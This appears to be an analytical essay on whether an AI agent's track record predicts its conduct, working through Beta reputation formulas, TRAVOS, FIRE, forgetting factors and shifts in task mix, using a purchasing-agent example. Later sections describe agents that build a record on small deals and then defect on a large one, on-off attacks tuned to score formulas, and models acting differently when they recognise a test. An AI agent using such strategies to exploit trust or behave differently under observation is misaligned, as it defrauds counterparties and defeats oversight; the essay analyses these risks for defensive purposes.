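# Whether an AI agent's track record predicts its future behaviour

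## What a track record is asked to predict

Trust models for software agents are methods for deciding how far one party should rely on a program that acts for another. Many start from a track record, which is the set of outcomes the first party has seen in its own dealings with the program. They treat the record as evidence of how the program tends to act and use it to predict the program's next action. That prediction is in doubt for agents that run on language models, because the same agent can act differently when the wording of a request, the available tools, the sum of money involved or the underlying model changes.

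Suppose a company's purchasing agent has placed 50 small orders with a supplier's agent, each worth about 200 dollars. Forty-eight went well, but in the other two the goods never came and the company lost its money. The purchasing agent must now decide whether to place a single order for 200,000 dollars, about twenty times the value of all the earlier orders combined.

Suppose that a good order earns the buyer 10 per cent of its price and a bad one loses the whole price. If *p* is the probability that the supplier's agent delivers, the large order is worth placing, on average, when *p* × 20,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 200,000, which means when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The success rate so far is 96 per cent, and at that rate the large order has an expected gain of 11,200 dollars. But if the agent delivers large orders only 85 per cent of the time, the order has an expected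 loss of 13,000 dollars. The buyer cannot tell from the 50 past orders which rate applies, because none of them was large. Those orders earned the buyer 560 dollars in all, and one failed large order would lose more than 350 times that amount.

Agents already trade with each other for small sums. In Project Deal, an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran among its own staff, 69 agents closed 186 deals with no human in the negotiations, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). The deals were worth more than 4,000 dollars in total, or roughly 20 dollars each. *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍's write-up of an interview for a Chinese financial news site, describes larger sums. In it, Vladimir Keil, head of the procurement start-up Lio, says his clients begin with negotiations of 10,000 or 20,000 dollars in which a person confirms each proposal. As trust grows,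 they raise the agent's authority from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands, and they keep engineers involved in contracts worth hundreds of millions. This is a vendor's account of its own customers, and the agent works for the buyer and not for the other side, but the step from small sums to large ones is the same.

Trust researchers would call the purchasing agent the trustor, the party deciding whether to rely on another, and the supplier's agent the trustee. In direct-experience trust, the trustor forecasts the trustee's conduct using only its own record of their past dealings, leaving out other buyers' ratings and the supplier's promises. The simplest models turn the two counts, 48 and 2, into a probability with a short formula based on the Beta distribution. Any such forecast works only if the trustee has a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way that persists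 across occasions.

The context varies from one occasion to the next. It covers everything about the occasion that can affect behaviour, such as the wording, the task, the tools, the counterpart and the earlier conversation. It also includes the stakes, meaning how much either side can gain or lose in one decision. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a high-stakes situation may put an agent under extreme pressure to defect, even if someone can vouch for its day-to-day performance. This reasoning applies to agents of any kind, not only language models. A supplier who cheats on a 200-dollar order gains little and loses a customer, but on a 200,000-dollar order the gain may outweigh the loss. A spotless record on small orders is therefore compatible with both an honest supplier and a dishonest one who is waiting for a large order.

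### The parts of an agent

The supplier's agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory and controlling code, acting under one name. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), a critique of reputation systems for such agents, divides an agent into six parts and stresses that each can change independently.

| Part | In the supplier's agent | What can change while the name stays |
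|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed after training, that turn text into probabilities for the next piece of text | The model's provider releases a new version, or the supplier switches to another model |
| Controlling code | The program that calls the model, reads its output and carries out the action | The developer alters the rules for retries, time limits or errors |
| Memory | Stored notes on customers and past orders | Each order adds notes; the operator can edit or erase them, and an attacker can plant false ones |
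| Prompt | Standing instructions, for example to check stock before accepting an order | The supplier rewrites an instruction |
| Tools | Access to the stock database, the payment system and email | The supplier grants or withdraws access |
| Running context | The text of the current exchange | It is new with every order |

The running context belongs to the occasion. The other five parts make up the configuration: the model version, code, memory, prompt and tools on which the agent runs at a given moment. A buyer can rarely see the configuration. It sees a name, a network address or a payment account, which Hu and colleagues call the container, and the agent's record of 50 orders is attached to that. A dishonest operator can swap the configuration and keep the record, but the configuration can also change without any bad intent. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put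 a new version of a model behind an unchanged model name. The supplier itself may then not have noticed that its agent changed between order 30 and order 31.

One name may also cover a group of agents, with a program assigning tasks to several models in different configurations, so that the small orders and the large one go to different models from the start. Conversely, agents with different names may share a model. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most of the agents listed depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two rival suppliers may well run the same weights and differ only in prompt, tools and memory. A buyer who has dealt with one has then learned something about the other, though how much depends on which part of the agent was responsible for the good conduct.

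### Why the output varies

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate routine then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case from customer support in which the vocabulary has only four tokens, each naming an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of action *i* is

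p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of action *i*, the sum runs over all four actions, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that governs how evenly the probability spreads. With *T* = 1 the four actions have probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. A routine that always takes the highest-scoring token looks up the order every time. A routine that samples, drawing at random according to the probabilities, will now and then deny the request. Raising *T* to 2 lifts the probability of a denial to 7.9 per cent, with the model and its scores exactly as before.

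An outcome with a probability of 1.9 per cent can easily be missed, since there is about a 38 per cent chance that 50 independent draws contain no denial. One token can also matter a good deal, because an agent acts on its output. The token becomes a call to a tool, the tool's reply enters the text, and every later step starts from that altered text.

An operator can remove the sampling by always taking the most likely token, but some variation remains. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and according to *Stochastic CHAOS*, the composition of the batch can shift the arithmetic enough to change the reply to an identical prompt. The agent's surroundings also change, whatever the model's settings. For example, a stock database may show 40 units on Monday and none on Tuesday.

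This randomness alone doesn't seem to make an agent's behaviour hard to forecast, although Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, count it among the features that make it hard to find stable traits in such agents. A die is random, but its long-run frequencies are easy to predict. If the supplier's agent delivered with a fixed probability of 96 per cent on every order of every kind, its outcomes would vary, but its track record would be an excellent guide. A trustor would still be somewhat unsure of that probability after 50 orders, and more orders would reduce the uncertainty.

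A longer record of similar orders does not make the agent's behaviour any less dependent on context. The model computes its scores from all the text it receives, including the standing instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved notes and tool replies. Changing that text changes the scores, and therefore the probabilities. Perrier and Bennett describe models as highly sensitive to such changes, with small differences in wording adding up to large differences in output. They also point out that a model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. If the supplier's agent treats the buyer as a valued customer with 50 past orders, that is because its controlling code has fetched a note recording this and added it to the text.

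A model usually learns the stakes of a task from its input text. A human sales manager who receives a $200,000 order has a job to lose and a boss to answer to, while the model receives a larger number in the order form and perhaps a different contract and approval procedure. These changes in the text might make good conduct more likely, less likely or neither. The effect has to be measured, and results from small orders don't measure it.

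### Three questions in one record

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of how agents use memory, gives a compact formula that helps to separate the issues. At each step the agent's action *a* is a draw from a probability distribution:

a ~ π_θ(a | I, o, m), with m = Retrieve(M, o)

Here θ stands for the model weights, *I* for the standing instructions, *o* for what the agent observes on this occasion (such as the incoming order), *M* for the whole memory store, and *m* for the notes the agent retrieves from it.

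A track record can be used to predict whether an agent will do the same thing when given the same task again. To test this, a tester runs the agent on the task many times, keeping all the conditions fixed. Psychologists call the consistency of the results test-retest reliability.

Will the agent do the same on a different task? Here *o* changes, and *m* usually does too, because the agent retrieves notes that fit the observation. For a very large order, it may retrieve a credit policy that it never retrieved for a small one. Cross-situation consistency is how far behaviour in one kind of situation predicts behaviour in another. The 200,000-dollar order raises this question even if the goods are the same as before.

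Is the agent still the same configuration? That depends on whether θ, *I* and *M* have changed, along with the code and tools that the formula leaves out. Observing the agent's behaviour gives only indirect evidence of this, whereas inspecting the system or receiving an honest notice from the supplier would answer the question directly.

A bare count of 48 successes in 50 orders hides all three, because the success rate is 96 per cent wherever the two failures fall. If they fell at random among orders of every kind, about 4 per cent is a fair estimate of the chance that the next small order will fail. If the two failed orders were the only ones that asked for overnight delivery, the record is 48 out of 48 for ordinary delivery and 0 out of 2 for overnight, and the average describes neither. If both failures came among the first 12 orders and the supplier changed its model after the twelfth,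 the present configuration has a record of 38 out of 38. If the change came after order 46 and both failures followed it, the present configuration has a record of 2 out of 4.

A good answer to one question about an agent does not answer every other question about it. If an agent delivers every small order and defaults on every large one, it behaves consistently when the same order is repeated, but its record on small orders does not help predict what it will do with a large one. Changing an agent's model may improve its work overall and still alter how it treats a particular customer. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) explicitly separates the claim that the new model performs well from the claim that the agent's behaviour has survived the change, since the first can be true while the second is false. Its method begins by running the same configuration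 twice in separate sessions to measure how much behaviour varies when nothing has changed. Only a larger difference counts as an effect of the new model.

People disagree about whether an agent with a new model is the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its durable identity, memory and code, so it can move to another model and remain the same agent. Hu and colleagues hold that there is no determinate answer once the parts have changed. A user who wants an assistant to resume unfinished work after an upgrade has good reason to prefer the first view. The purchasing agent only needs to know whether the change altered the probability that a large order arrives, so it does not have to settle the disagreement. That probability can change even if the agent keeps its name, memory and code, and so counts as the same agent on a reasonable definition.

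### The kinds of evidence

Formal theory can show what a forecast is worth under given assumptions, and how a trustee that understands the forecasting method could exploit it. Researchers need controlled experiments to find out whether actual agents meet those assumptions. In these experiments, they fix the agent's configuration and vary one thing at a time. They repeat or reword a task to study reliability, and compare different kinds of tasks to study consistency. In economic games, which are small exchanges with defined payoffs, they can change the sum at stake or the description of the choice while keeping the options the same. Experiments with memory test whether an agent's past changes its later behaviour.

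Simulated markets allow the same control over a longer history. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents running on the same model trade for 30 simulated days. The experimenters can then switch 20 of them to a different model while every agent keeps its persona, stock and history. This isolates the effect of changing an agent's configuration while its name stays the same. The weakness of all such experiments is that no real money is at risk, and a model may act differently because it recognises that it is probably being tested.

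Records of deployed agents show how they behave when their actions have real consequences. But these records seldom include the full configuration behind each action, so a reader may be unable to tell which of several explanations accounts for a change in behaviour. Researchers who study model internals look for something stable underneath the behaviour. They measure the numerical activity inside a model as it produces text, and alter that activity to see what changes. Their results can indicate whether a trait such as honesty corresponds to a lasting feature of the model or to a character it adopts in a particular context. To use those results to predict how an agent will handle a 200,000-dollar order, a buyer would still need evidence that the feature governs the agent's behaviour on orders that large.

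## How trust models turn past outcomes into a forecast

Computer scientists developed the best-known trust models in the early 2000s for online markets and networks of interacting programs with different owners. The designers of those programs faced the same problem as the purchasing agent, although the programs did not run on language models. The simplest models count past outcomes. Others add a measure of confidence or give recent outcomes more weight.

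### Counting good and bad outcomes

Suppose the supplier's agent delivers each order with some fixed probability *p* that the buyer doesn't know. Before any dealings, the buyer considers every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, some values of *p* fit the record better than others, and the credibility of each value is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s. Statisticians call the resulting curve a Beta distribution. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, take the average of this curve as the forecast:

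expected success = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no record, the forecast is 0.5. One good delivery raises it to 0.67, and 48 good deliveries out of 50 give 49/52, or 0.942. This is a little below the raw success rate of 0.96 because the formula adds one good and one bad dealing to the record. At 0.942 the expected gain on the 200,000-dollar order is about 7,300 dollars, compared with 11,200 at the raw rate. The estimate is also uncertain, with about 15 per cent of the curve's area below 10/11, the success rate at which the large order breaks even. The order could therefore be a bad bet even if large orders are no different from small ones.

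Jøsang and Ismail designed their system to pool ratings from many customers, but the arithmetic is the same for a single buyer. A rating can be partly good and partly bad, so a late delivery might add half a point to both the good and the bad counts. They also suggest that a high-value transaction could carry more weight, so that the overall rating doesn't depend mostly on many trivial deals.

Weighting past orders by price does not solve the purchasing agent's problem. Suppose the buyer had already placed one 200,000-dollar order and counted it as 1,000 small ones. The forecast would be 0.997 if that order had succeeded and 0.047 if it had failed, so a single outcome would count as much as a thousand independent observations. The forecast would also be the same whether the next order was small or large, because the formula includes the value of past orders but not the value of the order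 under consideration.

### Confidence in the estimate

The forecast alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) uses the same formula and adds a measure of confidence. It assumes each trustee has an intrinsic probability of meeting its obligations to a given trustor, and defines trust as the trustor's estimate of it. Confidence is the share of the area under the Beta curve that lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.05 either way, a record of 48 successes in 50 gives a confidence of about 0.92. Five successes in five give a forecast of 0.857 with a confidence of only 0.28. A trustor whose confidence falls below a set minimum asks other agents for their experiences.

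High confidence means that the buyer has plenty of evidence, but that evidence may not apply to the next order. An agent may behave differently when asked for a different service, so Teacy and colleagues assume that all the interactions in a record took place "under similar obligations" and recommend assessing different obligations separately.

TRAVOS's forecast depends on whether the buyer considers a 200,000-dollar order a similar obligation to a 200-dollar one, and the model has no rule for deciding this. If the buyer considers them similar, the forecast is 0.942 with a confidence of 0.92. Otherwise the buyer has no relevant record, and the forecast is 0.5 with a confidence of 0.10, the same as for a stranger.

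TRAVOS also treats the intrinsic probability as constant. Its designers conclude that this is "an unsafe assumption" in many cases and leave its removal to future work. Their simulations could not show how much harm the assumption does, because they set the probability of success for each of the 101 simulated providers before the experiment began and kept it constant. Estimates from direct experience became more accurate as the number of dealings grew, as they should when the probability being estimated does not change.

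### Giving recent outcomes more weight

The Beta reputation system has an optional remedy for change. Jøsang and Ismail observe that an agent "may change its behaviour over time", and they propose a forgetting factor, *f*, between 0 and 1. After each dealing, the trustor multiplies both running totals by *f* and then adds the new outcome:

r_new = f × r_old + (1 if the outcome was good, otherwise 0)

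s_new = f × s_old + (1 if the outcome was bad, otherwise 0)

An outcome from *n* dealings ago therefore has a weight of *f* to the power *n*. If *f* is 1, all outcomes count equally, and if it is 0, only the latest counts.

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives a small example with a decay factor of 0.5, which halves the weight of earlier outcomes each time a new one is added. An agent succeeds five times and then fails once. Without decay, the forecast probability that it succeeds next time is 0.75. With decay, it is just under 0.5, because the five successes together count for about as much as one new success.

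With a milder factor of 0.9, the forecast still reacts quickly. Suppose the supplier's agent delivers 95 per cent of orders for 50 dealings, and then a change of model cuts its true rate to 50 per cent. Without forgetting, the expected totals after *k* further dealings are 47.5 + 0.5*k* good outcomes out of 50 + *k*. The forecast is (48.5 + 0.5*k*) / (52 + *k*), which first falls below 0.7 when *k* reaches 61. With a factor of 0.9, the expected totals after the first 50 dealings are about 9.45 good outcomes out of 9.95. Six dealings later they are about 7.37 out of 9.97, and the forecast is (7.37 + 1) / (9.97 + 2), or just under 0.70, so the buyer gets the warning after 6 orders instead of 61.

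The drawback of this speed is a short memory. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the forecast never rests on the equivalent of more than ten outcomes, however long the record. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put the figure at eight in their text, but their proposition gives ten.) The highest forecast a perfect record can produce is therefore 11/12, or 0.917, barely above the break-even rate of 0.909 for the large order. One failure lowers the forecast to 0.833, and the agent then needs 23 good deliveries in a row to bring it back above break-even. If the supplier's agent really delivered 96 per cent of orders of every size, the large order would always be a good bet. Yet the buyer's forecast would favour it less than 40 per cent of the time, because that requires 23 successes in a row.

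ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that discounting the past is a mistake when an agent's behaviour never changes. They report one published rule for choosing the discount factor, f = 1 − 1/m, where *m* is roughly the number of dealings over which behaviour can plausibly have stayed the same. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten dealings. But they found no method for estimating *m*, so the trustor has to know how fast the agent changes before it can measure the change. A fixed factor also makes it predictable how long a trustee will take to regain trust after bad conduct, which a dishonest trustee can exploit.

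Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, weight outcomes by their age on the clock, while the forgetting factor counts how many dealings have passed since. Their model, FIRE, draws on four sources of trust, of which only one, interaction trust, comes from the trustor's own dealings. After each dealing the trustor gives a rating from −1 to +1 on a particular term, such as quality or honesty. The forecast for that term is the weighted average of its ratings, where each rating has the weight

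weight = exp(−Δt / λ)

Here Δt is the age of the rating and λ sets how fast the weight declines. A λ of about 7.2 days halves the weight every five days. Huynh and colleagues weight ratings this way because older ones "may become out-of-date quickly", and for the same reason they store only a limited number of the latest ratings.

If the buyer and supplier then stop trading for a month, all the weights shrink in the same proportion, so the average stays the same. A separate reliability score falls, because it depends on the total weight of the ratings as well as on how widely they vary. The measure of variation is meant to identify volatile agents, but it doesn't distinguish random failures from those that depend on context. A supplier's agent that fails 4 per cent of orders at random gets the same variation score as one that fails every overnight order and no others, if overnight orders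 are 4 per cent of the total.

The table shows these methods applied to the record of 48 good orders and 2 bad ones, assuming one order a day and a forecast on the day of the last order. FIRE's ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1 for comparison.

| Method | Both failures at the start | Both failures at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Beta formula without forgetting (also TRAVOS) | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| Beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.757 |
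| FIRE, with weights halving every five days | above 0.999 | 0.758 |

Every method puts the forecast above break-even if the failures came at the start, but the two that weight recent outcomes more heavily put it far below if the failures came at the end. None of these figures depends on the size of the next order.

### Stationarity and exchangeability

Trust models use forgetting because stationarity, the assumption that the probabilities governing behaviour do not change over time, can fail. The plain Beta formula depends on this assumption, since the Beta model, as ElSalamouny and colleagues describe it, uses one fixed probability to represent an agent's behaviour "invariantly in time". A new model behind the supplier's account or a rewritten prompt can make the assumption false overnight.

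Exchangeability is the assumption that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. The order then carries no information, so a buyer can ignore the dates and keep only the counts of successes and failures. Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable sequence of successes and failures behaves as if each outcome were an independent draw with the same unknown probability of success. The Beta formula gives the right answer in this case, provided that the buyer's initial view of that probability is reasonable.

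A process can be stationary without being exchangeable. ElSalamouny and colleagues represent an agent by a hidden Markov model, in which the agent moves between internal states that an outsider cannot see. Each state has a fixed success rate, and the chances of moving between states are also fixed. In their example, one state produces mostly successes, and the agent has only a 1 per cent chance of leaving it at each step. In the other, less stable state, 95 per cent of outcomes are failures. The overall success rate settles down in the long run, but outcomes come in streaks, so after several failures in a row, another failure is much more likely than the overall average suggests. Recency weighting helps with this kind of agent, but how much depends heavily on how long the agent tends to stay in each state.

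A forecast requires the next outcome to belong to the same pool as the past ones. The 50 small orders may be exchangeable with each other, with no trend or streaks, while the large order belongs to a different pool.

The old formula can work well even with language models when an agent's disposition stays fixed. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties run by language models negotiated a series of projects, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. In one version of the experiment, every agent reported after each game how many positive and negative observations it had made of each counterpart, and a program turned these counts into trust scores with the Beta formula and a forgetting factor. The scores reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. However, the experimenters had fixed the saboteur's disposition themselves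 by keeping its instructions the same from game to game while the projects changed. Accurate scores also did not lead to significantly more agreements unless the agents received guidance on how to use them.

### When the mix of tasks changes

An average can mislead even if the agent never changes and succeeds at a fixed rate in each kind of task. Let *a_c* be the share of past dealings that took place in context *c*, *b_c* the share of future dealings that will, and *p_c* the agent's success rate in that context. Over a long record, the observed success rate approaches the first of these sums, while the rate that the trustor will meet in future is the second:

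record = Σ_c a_c × p_c

future = Σ_c b_c × p_c

Subtracting one from the other gives the error of a forecast that projects the record forward:

record − future = Σ_c (a_c − b_c) × p_c

Suppose that 95 per cent of an agent's past tasks were routine, with a success rate of 0.99, and 5 per cent were large, with a success rate of 0.80. Its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 0.98. If the next task is large, the correct forecast is 0.80, so the overall rate is too high by 0.18. On the purchasing agent's terms, a success rate of 0.98 would mean an average gain of about 15,700 dollars on the large order, while 0.80 would mean an average loss of 24,000 dollars.

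With two contexts, the error reduces to a product:

error = (future share of large tasks − past share of large tasks) × (routine success rate − large success rate)

In the example this is 0.95 × 0.19. The product is zero if the next task comes from the same mix as the past ones, or if the agent does equally well at both kinds. Otherwise a longer record doesn't help, because it reduces the random error around 0.98 and makes the buyer more confident in the wrong number. Forgetting older outcomes doesn't help either, because the recent tasks contain the same mix.

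A change in the mix of tasks can also look like a change in the agent. If large tasks rise from 5 per cent of the total to half, the average success rate falls from 0.98 to about 0.90, and a buyer that sees only outcomes may conclude that the agent has deteriorated. Missing a real decline on large tasks, which matter most, is more dangerous. If the agent's success rate on them drops from 0.80 to 0.40 while their share falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the average rises slightly, from 0.981 to 0.984.

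### Taking the situation into account

Teacy and colleagues recommend keeping a separate record for each kind of task. This removes the error caused by a change in the mix of tasks, but it leaves much less evidence for each forecast. If 5 per cent of tasks are large, a record of 50 contains only two or three large ones. If there were two and both went well, the Beta formula gives a forecast of 0.75 for the next large task, but the confidence that the true success rate is within 0.05 of that forecast is only 0.17. Dividing the record again by counterpart, tools or wording would soon leave most of the categories empty.

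Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis, one of the first formal treatments of trust between programs, distinguishes general trust in an agent from situational trust, which is trust in that agent in a particular situation. *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation* (Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths, 2008) argues that choosing a partner well requires information about how agents behave in different situations. Its model accounts for both the relevance and the age of past experience.

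The buyer's decision can depend on how relevant the small orders are to the large one. Suppose the buyer counts each small order as a fraction *w* of a large one, a value that can't be determined from the record itself. The forecast for the large order is then (48*w* + 1) / (50*w* + 2), which is 0.83 if *w* is 0.1 and 0.942 if *w* is 1. It passes the break-even rate when *w* is about 0.32, so the buyer should place the order only if a small order counts for more than about a third of a large one as evidence.

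Trust researchers have also used hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate from data how relevant an agent's record in one context is to another. Such a model gives each context its own success rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. The closer together an agent's success rates are across nineteen kinds of task, the more they tell us about its likely success rate on a twentieth. This approach requires a weaker assumption than full exchangeability, because outcomes need to be interchangeable only within a context, and contexts only with each other.

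The purchasing agent could not estimate the spread from its own record, which covers only one context. It would need other data, such as how similar agents had performed on both small and large orders. It would also have to assume that a large order is comparable to the other contexts, with no special reason to go worse. That assumption is false if a dishonest supplier gains far more by cheating on a large order, and even a good estimate of the spread across routine tasks would then give the wrong answer.

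Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) openly make the simplifying assumption that each agent in their model has a "fixed type", so that it does not respond to incentives or treat one participant differently from another. They limit this assumption to suitable settings, such as a service provider that does not favour some of its customers. In his doctoral thesis, ElSalamouny calls the assumption of fixed behaviour the "main limitation" of frameworks that use the Beta model.

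In their critique of reputation systems, Hu and colleagues say that the field uncritically adopted the assumptions of stationary behaviour and persistent identity. As evidence, they say that Jøsang and Ismail explicitly state that behaviour follows a fixed probability distribution, "invariantly in time". The 2002 paper contains no such statement, and its section on forgetting starts from the premise that behaviour may change over time. The wording closely matches a description of the Beta model that ElSalamouny and colleagues published seven years later, in a paper about what to do when the assumption fails. Hu and colleagues are right that TRAVOS gives all past interactions equal weight, but its designers had already said that this needed to change. FIRE discounts old ratings, as did two earlier systems, SPORAS and Regret, according to Huynh and colleagues.

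Hu and colleagues also say that three major surveys of trust models, from 2005, 2013 and 2015, systematically overlook stationarity because they never use it to classify the models. If so, the criticism of the surveys is fair, but it doesn't show that modellers overlooked changing behaviour. A survey's categories reflect what its writers chose to compare, and modellers had been writing about changing behaviour since at least 2002.

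The criticism is much stronger when applied to how Jøsang and Ismail treat identity. They assume that the system has authenticated every agent and that no agent can change its identity. A supplier can replace the AI model behind its account and still meet both conditions. The forgetting factor will respond to the replacement only after the new model's orders start to fail.

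## Agents that build a reputation and then exploit it

The supplier's agent might have delivered its 48 good orders only to win the large one. Trust researchers call this reputation milking, which means building a good record and then exploiting the trust it earns. It is harder to forecast than random failure or an accidental change of model, because an agent that understands the scoring formula can act to get the score it wants.

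### Why a selfish seller behaves well at first

Economists came to the problem through a puzzle about price wars. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can start a price war, which hurts both sides, or accept the rival, which costs it less. Reinhard Selten showed that the obvious strategy, fighting the first rivals to frighten off later ones, fails if everyone knows the chain's payoffs and the number of towns. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it accepts the competing shop. A fight in the second-to-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last, so the chain accepts the rival there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

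*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes this story by giving the rivals a small suspicion that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because giving way once would prove that it is ordinary. In the paper's example, a rival gains half a unit by opening unopposed and loses half a unit in a price war. If the rivals begin with a one-in-ten suspicion, they stay away until only three towns remain. Even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion keeps them away while more than ten remain.

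Kreps and Wilson's chain wants a reputation for toughness, but the same logic applies to honesty. Suppose a supplier will receive a series of 200-dollar orders, and the buyer knows how many are left. An honest supplier always delivers. A selfish one cares only about money, so it will certainly keep the payment for the last order without delivering. As before, an order is worth placing if the chance of delivery is at least 10/11. The buyer therefore places the last order only if the probability that the supplier is honest is at least 10/11. With *n* orders left, a probability of (10/11)^n is enough, because even a selfish supplier may deliver to get later orders.

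If the buyer starts out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the supplier is honest, this condition holds while at least 49 orders remain, and a selfish supplier delivers every time while at least 50 remain. In a series of 100 orders, the first 51 therefore arrive whether the supplier is honest or selfish. The Beta forecast is then 52/53, or 0.981. But since both kinds of supplier would have produced the same record, the buyer should still believe there is a 1 per cent chance that this one is honest.

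The forecast of 0.981 is nearly right for the next 200-dollar order, which has about a 97 per cent chance of arriving, because even a selfish supplier has a lot of future business to protect. If the buyer instead unexpectedly offers an order so large that a selfish supplier would gain more by cheating than from all later trade, the chance of delivery is 1 per cent. That is the probability of honesty the buyer started with, and in this model 51 good deliveries do not change it. A buyer that had started at 90 per cent would still be at 90 per cent.

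Real records are usually a little more informative than this. Kreps and Wilson also found that a chain gives way to the first rival if it discounts future profits heavily enough. A long record of good conduct therefore rules out some suppliers, including those too impatient to wait for a larger prize and those not competent enough to deliver, but it does not rule out a patient and competent cheat.

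Human sellers seem to behave worse shortly before they leave a market. In a 2010 study of eBay, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found a 44 per cent rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site, according to *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The rise could come from sellers who stopped protecting a reputation they no longer needed. It could also come from sellers who were running out of cash, delivered badly and then closed without having planned to do either, or from bad ratings driving sellers away.

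### Why a reputation can wear out

Rivals in the chain-store story see exactly what the chain does, but a buyer often has only a noisy sign of a supplier's conduct. A parcel can arrive late even if the supplier took every care. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies what happens to a reputation when conduct is hard to observe in this way and the relationship has no fixed end.

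The model's long-lived player is either a committed type, which always acts the same way, or a normal type, which maximises its own payoff. The result covers cases where the committed type's conduct would not be in the normal player's immediate interest, such as taking extra care over an order that the buyer has already paid for. If the noisy signals would eventually let an observer tell one fixed way of acting from another, then in every equilibrium the observers almost certainly learn that a normal player is normal, so its reputation for being committed cannot last forever.

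A long record makes each new signal less important. The Beta formula shows this effect, although Cripps and colleagues analyse a different rule. One failure after 10 successes lowers the forecast from 0.917 to 0.846, but one failure after 1,000 successes lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.998. A supplier with a long record can therefore save money on a single order with almost no damage to its reputation, and it faces the same temptation on every order. Many small lapses together make late parcels more frequent, which eventually exposes the supplier. If buyers could see every lapse directly, the first one would expose the supplier, and the threat of losing its reputation could keep it honest indefinitely.

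The theorem is about the long run and does not give the number of dealings after which a reputation collapses. Earlier work by Fudenberg and Levine, which Cripps and colleagues discuss, found that a sufficiently patient player can still profit from its reputation for a long time at the start. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can matter in the long run if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type, for example if the type sometimes changes. Replacing an agent's model or prompt could have this effect. Buyers who knew such changes were possible would never be quite sure of the agent's type, so the supplier would always have a reason to keep demonstrating good behaviour. But the changes would also make the agent's past outcomes a poorer guide to its future behaviour.

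### Small deals first, then a large one

A seller that knows how a trust score works can exploit it with a simple strategy. In a value-imbalance attack, the seller builds a good reputation on cheap deals, then cheats on an expensive one. Lei and colleagues trace this attack to 2009 work by Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen.

Suppose a seller honestly completes 40 deals of $5 each. The buyer's Beta score for the seller rises to 41/42, or 0.976. The seller then offers something for $2,000, takes the money and sends nothing. It has gained ten times the total value of the honest deals, and its score falls only to 41/43, or 0.953.

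At a score of 0.953, the next 2,000-dollar order still has an expected gain of about 98 dollars on the purchasing agent's terms, so a buyer that followed the score mechanically would place it. The buyer would stop only after four betrayals, when the score reaches 0.891. By then it would have lost 8,000 dollars to a seller whose honest deals had earned the buyer 20 dollars.

Weighting outcomes by value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, would stop this sooner. If each 5 dollars counts as one dealing, the first betrayal counts as 400 failures and the score drops to 0.093. But the score before the betrayal is still 0.976, so weighting protects the buyer only from the second large loss.

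In on-off behaviour, the agent alternates between good and bad conduct so that its score stays acceptable or recovers in time for the next opportunity. Suppose a buyer places small orders regardless of the seller's score, but places large ones only when the score is at least 10/11. Under the plain Beta formula, the seller then needs ten good deliveries to offset each betrayal, so it can go on indefinitely stealing one large order for every ten small ones it delivers.

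Forgetting changes how many good deliveries an agent needs to make up for its betrayals. Whether this helps or hurts the agent depends on how the betrayals are grouped. The table gives the number needed after a run of betrayals, and its second column assumes that the agent had a long, spotless record before the run.

| Betrayals in a row | Plain Beta formula | Forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
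| 1 | 10 | 23 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 |
| 4 | 40 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 41 |

If the buyer gradually forgets past orders, this makes it harder for an agent to recover from a single betrayal but easier to recover from four or more in a row, because the earlier betrayals are already fading while the agent repairs its record. An agent with ten orders in hand can fail all ten before the buyer reacts, and the buyer will trust it with a large order again after 41 small deliveries. The agent can repeat this for as long as the buyer keeps placing small orders.

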